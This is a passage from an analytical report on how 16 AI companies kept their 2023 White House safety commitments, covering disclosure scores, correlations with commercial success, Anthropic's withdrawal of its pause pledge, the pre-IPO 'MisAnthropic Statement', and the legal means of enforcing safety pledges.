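| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce, probably Adobe |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The published paper lists Adobe's score as 36.7%, but its averages for groups of companies work out only if Adobe scored 50%. The average for all 16 companies is 52.5% with the listed score and 53.3% with a score of 50%. The paper's results give 53.3%. The abstract on the journal's web page gives 52%, while the abstract in the published paper gives 54%, which fits neither calculation and may come from another draft.

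Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them scored zero, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met only two of the three indicators. (The paper's results section also gives an average of 22.9%, which is impossible. With 11 zeros and no full marks, the average can't exceed 21%.) A low score is weak evidence of bad security, because companies have good reason to keep their defences secret and some signatories hardly developed models of their own.

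Companies had their highest average score, 92%, on the commitment to mark AI-made sound and pictures, partly because Wang and colleagues gave all four points to the half of signatories whose models produced neither. Anthropic was one of them, and its overall score would fall from 80% to 77% without those four indicators. Apple did make such models and earned none of the four points. It earned four points on the other commitments, for an overall score of 13%. A company without such models would have received the same score without earning any other points.

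The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments fitted the July group's existing business better. Forum membership also raised scores directly, because it earned most members a point for sharing information about risks.

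Because the study used only companies' own publications, a zero can mean that a company broke a promise or that it kept it without publishing evidence. A company could also earn a point despite contrary behaviour. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. OpenAI ranked first in the year it dissolved its Superalignment team, which never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. That promise could not affect the score because it was not among the eight commitments and the evidence that OpenAI broke it came from insiders.

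### What other reviewers found

In July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting.

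Transformer judged the companies' record "patchy" the same month. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. Microsoft and Meta did not seem to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger listed in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which might be an early sign that a model can copy itself.

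Stein-Perlman also complained that OpenAI's scheme for rewarding reports of flaws excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI both of the available points for that commitment. OpenAI may have improved the scheme by December, but the two assessments also set different standards. A score built from yes-or-no indicators doesn't show whether a scheme is generous or narrow. Testing raises the same problem, because a company can truthfully report that it tests its models whether it spends a week or three months doing so. OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites.

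In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories about their progress on the White House commitments and about a separate February 2024 accord on deceptive AI content in elections. Google addressed the White House commitments one by one. Amazon replied 12 days after the deadline, and its answer (Schrantz, 2025) described red-teaming and invisible watermarks in general terms without following the numbered commitments.

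The Brennan Center's February 2025 ratings concerned the elections accord. For these ratings, the centre accepted the companies' written claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information (*How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI*, 2025). The inquiry therefore produced useful statements from companies about the White House commitments, but did not independently test whether those statements were true.

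The commitments did not end when Biden left office, but only some of the 16 companies would say explicitly that they planned to keep them, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

### Setting the scores beside the returns

The obvious test is to rank the 16 companies by score, rank them again by commercial success, and see whether the two orders agree. A rank correlation measures this on a scale from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. If n companies have no real link between score and success, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about

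1 ÷ √(n − 1),

which is 0.26 for 16 companies. A result has to be about twice that size, or 0.5, to stand out from chance by the usual standard. A modest reward for keeping promises would probably go unnoticed.

No comparable sales figures exist for all 16 companies anyway, because they sell such different things. Some measures used in earlier chapters do cover a few of the signatories:

| Company | Disclosure score | Change in net public trust, April 2025 to April 2026 (Morning Consult) | Share of the business market, 2023 and late 2025 (Menlo) |
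|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | −2.2 points | 50%, then 27% |
| Anthropic | 80% | a little over +1 | 12%, then 40% |
| Google | 77% | +6 (Gemini) | –, then 21% |
| Microsoft | 73% | −0.6 (Copilot) | – |
| Meta | 67% | −5 (Meta AI) | – |
| Apple | 13% | a little over +1 (Apple Intelligence) | – |

For the six companies with trust figures, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × 33.5 ÷ (6 × 35) ≈ 0.04,

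where 33.5 is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks, with Anthropic and Apple tied on trust. That is practically zero. Leaving out Apple raises it to 0.3, but with so few companies even 0.3 means very little. Six companies would need a correlation of nearly 0.9 to stand out from chance.

The market shares also don't support the idea that disclosure helps a company commercially. OpenAI had the highest score but lost almost half of its share, while Anthropic more than tripled its share. Their scores differ by only one indicator out of 30, which can hardly explain such different results.

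Apple is the clearest case of a company that disclosed little and suffered no visible harm. It signed late and published almost nothing that earned a point, yet trust in its AI brand rose slightly. But Apple's customers buy phones, and few of them would have looked for a report on its language model. Palantir and Inflection make a better comparison. Both scored 37%, so how much they disclosed about their promises does not explain why Palantir's share price more than quadrupled in 2024 while Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft.

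A strong correlation would not have settled the matter either. A rich company can pay for safety teams, technical reports and lawyers to review them, and it can also pay for the chips and salespeople that bring growth. Suppose wealth has a correlation of 0.7 with disclosure and 0.7 with growth, and nothing else connects the two. Disclosure and growth will then have a correlation of

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49,

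almost enough to pass the test with 16 companies, although disclosing more earned nobody a dollar. A better study would score the same companies every year and check whether those that improved went on to do better than before. Wang and colleagues scored them once.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Another test is to compare the same company before and after it withdraws a promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

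Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead includes a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports with provisions for outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. These are mostly commitments to plan and publish. They may make Anthropic easier to check, but publishing a worrying report is a much smaller sacrifice than halting work on a new model.

One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is a serious argument, because if Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not, the world might get equally dangerous models from companies that took less care. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business.

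Whether Anthropic broke its word is open to dispute. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy also committed the company to regular updates, so readers knew it could change. But thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that they could not rely on any AI company's safety promises. If that view spread, Anthropic's decision also lowered the value of promises that other companies were still keeping.

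Anthropic had made what CSET in 2023 called a "tying hands" commitment, a public promise that would be damaging to break, so it should have lost business when it dropped the promise in February 2026. Its revenue shows no sign of this, as sales in the first half of 2026 were 14 times those of a year earlier. But the new policy took effect on the same day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, and the company then lost some business and gained new users because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The sales figures therefore can't show whether any customers left over the dropped promise.

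Growth that fast could also hide a loss of customers. If customers who provided 3% of revenue had left over the new policy while sales to everyone else doubled, revenue would still have risen by 94%. The change might even have raised the company's value. Shareholders had lowered the value of companies that made specific climate promises, and after February investors had less reason to fear that Anthropic would one day have to stop selling its best product. Interviews with customers who left, or with researchers who turned down job offers, could separate these effects. The Zeki Data staff figures that favoured Anthropic most were for 2025, before the change.

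Anthropic kept its standing relative to its rivals. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded AI companies on safety and put Anthropic first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments. Customers who objected to Anthropic's retreat therefore had no obviously better company to switch to, so Anthropic had less to lose by loosening its pledges than if its competitors had kept theirs.

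### "Not a safe AI company"

The most public attack on Anthropic's reputation came on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit whose warning about extinction Amodei had signed in 2023, organised the statement.

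According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organisers' main charges were that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and presented its work on self-improving AI to investors as an advantage despite warning that such AI could escape human control. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, along with people who wanted AI developed as fast as possible. Some had competing interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI. About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*.

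Anthropic had already addressed the pause in February, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors continued. The lobbying charge is harder to judge. For example, Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047 but cautiously backed the amended bill.

The signatories assumed that a reputation for safety had helped Anthropic win money, staff and influence. They singled the company out for this reason, while acknowledging that its rivals were in the same race. The statement includes no estimate of how much the reputation was worth, but the signatories, who agree on little else about AI, thought it valuable enough to attack just before a share sale.

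Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price, while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale had fully used their right to buy 15% more shares at the offer price. That raised the total to $93.5 billion. Seven companies, among them the signatories Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

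The statement may still have had an effect. The registration for the sale took effect on the day the statement appeared, when the offer was already three weeks old and most large investors had probably made up their minds. New shares also often jump on their first day because banks tend to price them cautiously. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, values the whole company at $1.3 trillion, apparently using a narrower count of shares than the $1.5 trillion reported earlier. If the statement lowered that value by 1%, it cost shareholders $13 billion, but nobody could pick out such a loss on a day when the shares opened at $111.50 and fell to about $97 within half an hour.

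The damage to Anthropic may be slower and affect hiring more than finances. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Members of that movement had supplied staff and ideas, and had spoken well of the company to officials. If they now steer young researchers elsewhere, the effect will appear in later hiring figures rather than in the first week's share price.

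### What the law can do about a broken pledge

A public promise also gives a company's critics something to sue over. A claim is deceptive under the Federal Trade Commission's standard only if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A false statement about the present, such as "outside experts tested this model", is easier to challenge than a broken promise, because the company may have intended to keep the promise when it made it.

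A pledge that earned a company little is also harder to enforce, because the claim must matter to consumers. If few customers bought a product because of the White House commitments, a company accused of breaking them can argue that it misled few people into buying anything.

The commission normally has to obtain an order against a company and can seek fines only if the company violates it, so the penalty for a first offence is usually small and does little to deter a careless company. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 because it had violated an earlier order on privacy.

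State law has begun to penalize companies for breaking their own safety policies. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Secretly breaking a promise is therefore riskier, but a company can still withdraw one openly, as Anthropic did in February.

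Promises to investors carry more legal risk. People who buy shares in an initial public offering can sue over a false statement of an important fact in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection that listed companies usually have for forecasts does not cover these offerings. Courts often treat vague statements, such as that a company cares deeply about safety, as ordinary sales talk that can't support a lawsuit, so lawyers have a reason to prefer them. Wang and colleagues recommended instead that companies make commitments precise enough for outsiders to verify that they were kept. Such pledges are more credible, but they are also easier to use against the company in court.

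Investors who bought Anthropic's shares would have little to claim in the meantime, because damages in these cases depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offer price. The shares closed well above that price on their first day.

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices. Claims Journal reports that, in addition to damages, they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, and that they cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity. SpaceX's division, formerly xAI, never signed the White House commitments, so the case does not depend on a broken pledge. The lawsuit gives executives a reason to speak less frankly about danger, because the plaintiffs are using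 the warnings that made those executives look responsible in 2023 as evidence against them.

By early December 2026 no court or regulator was known to have penalised any company for breaking a safety pledge made in 2023.
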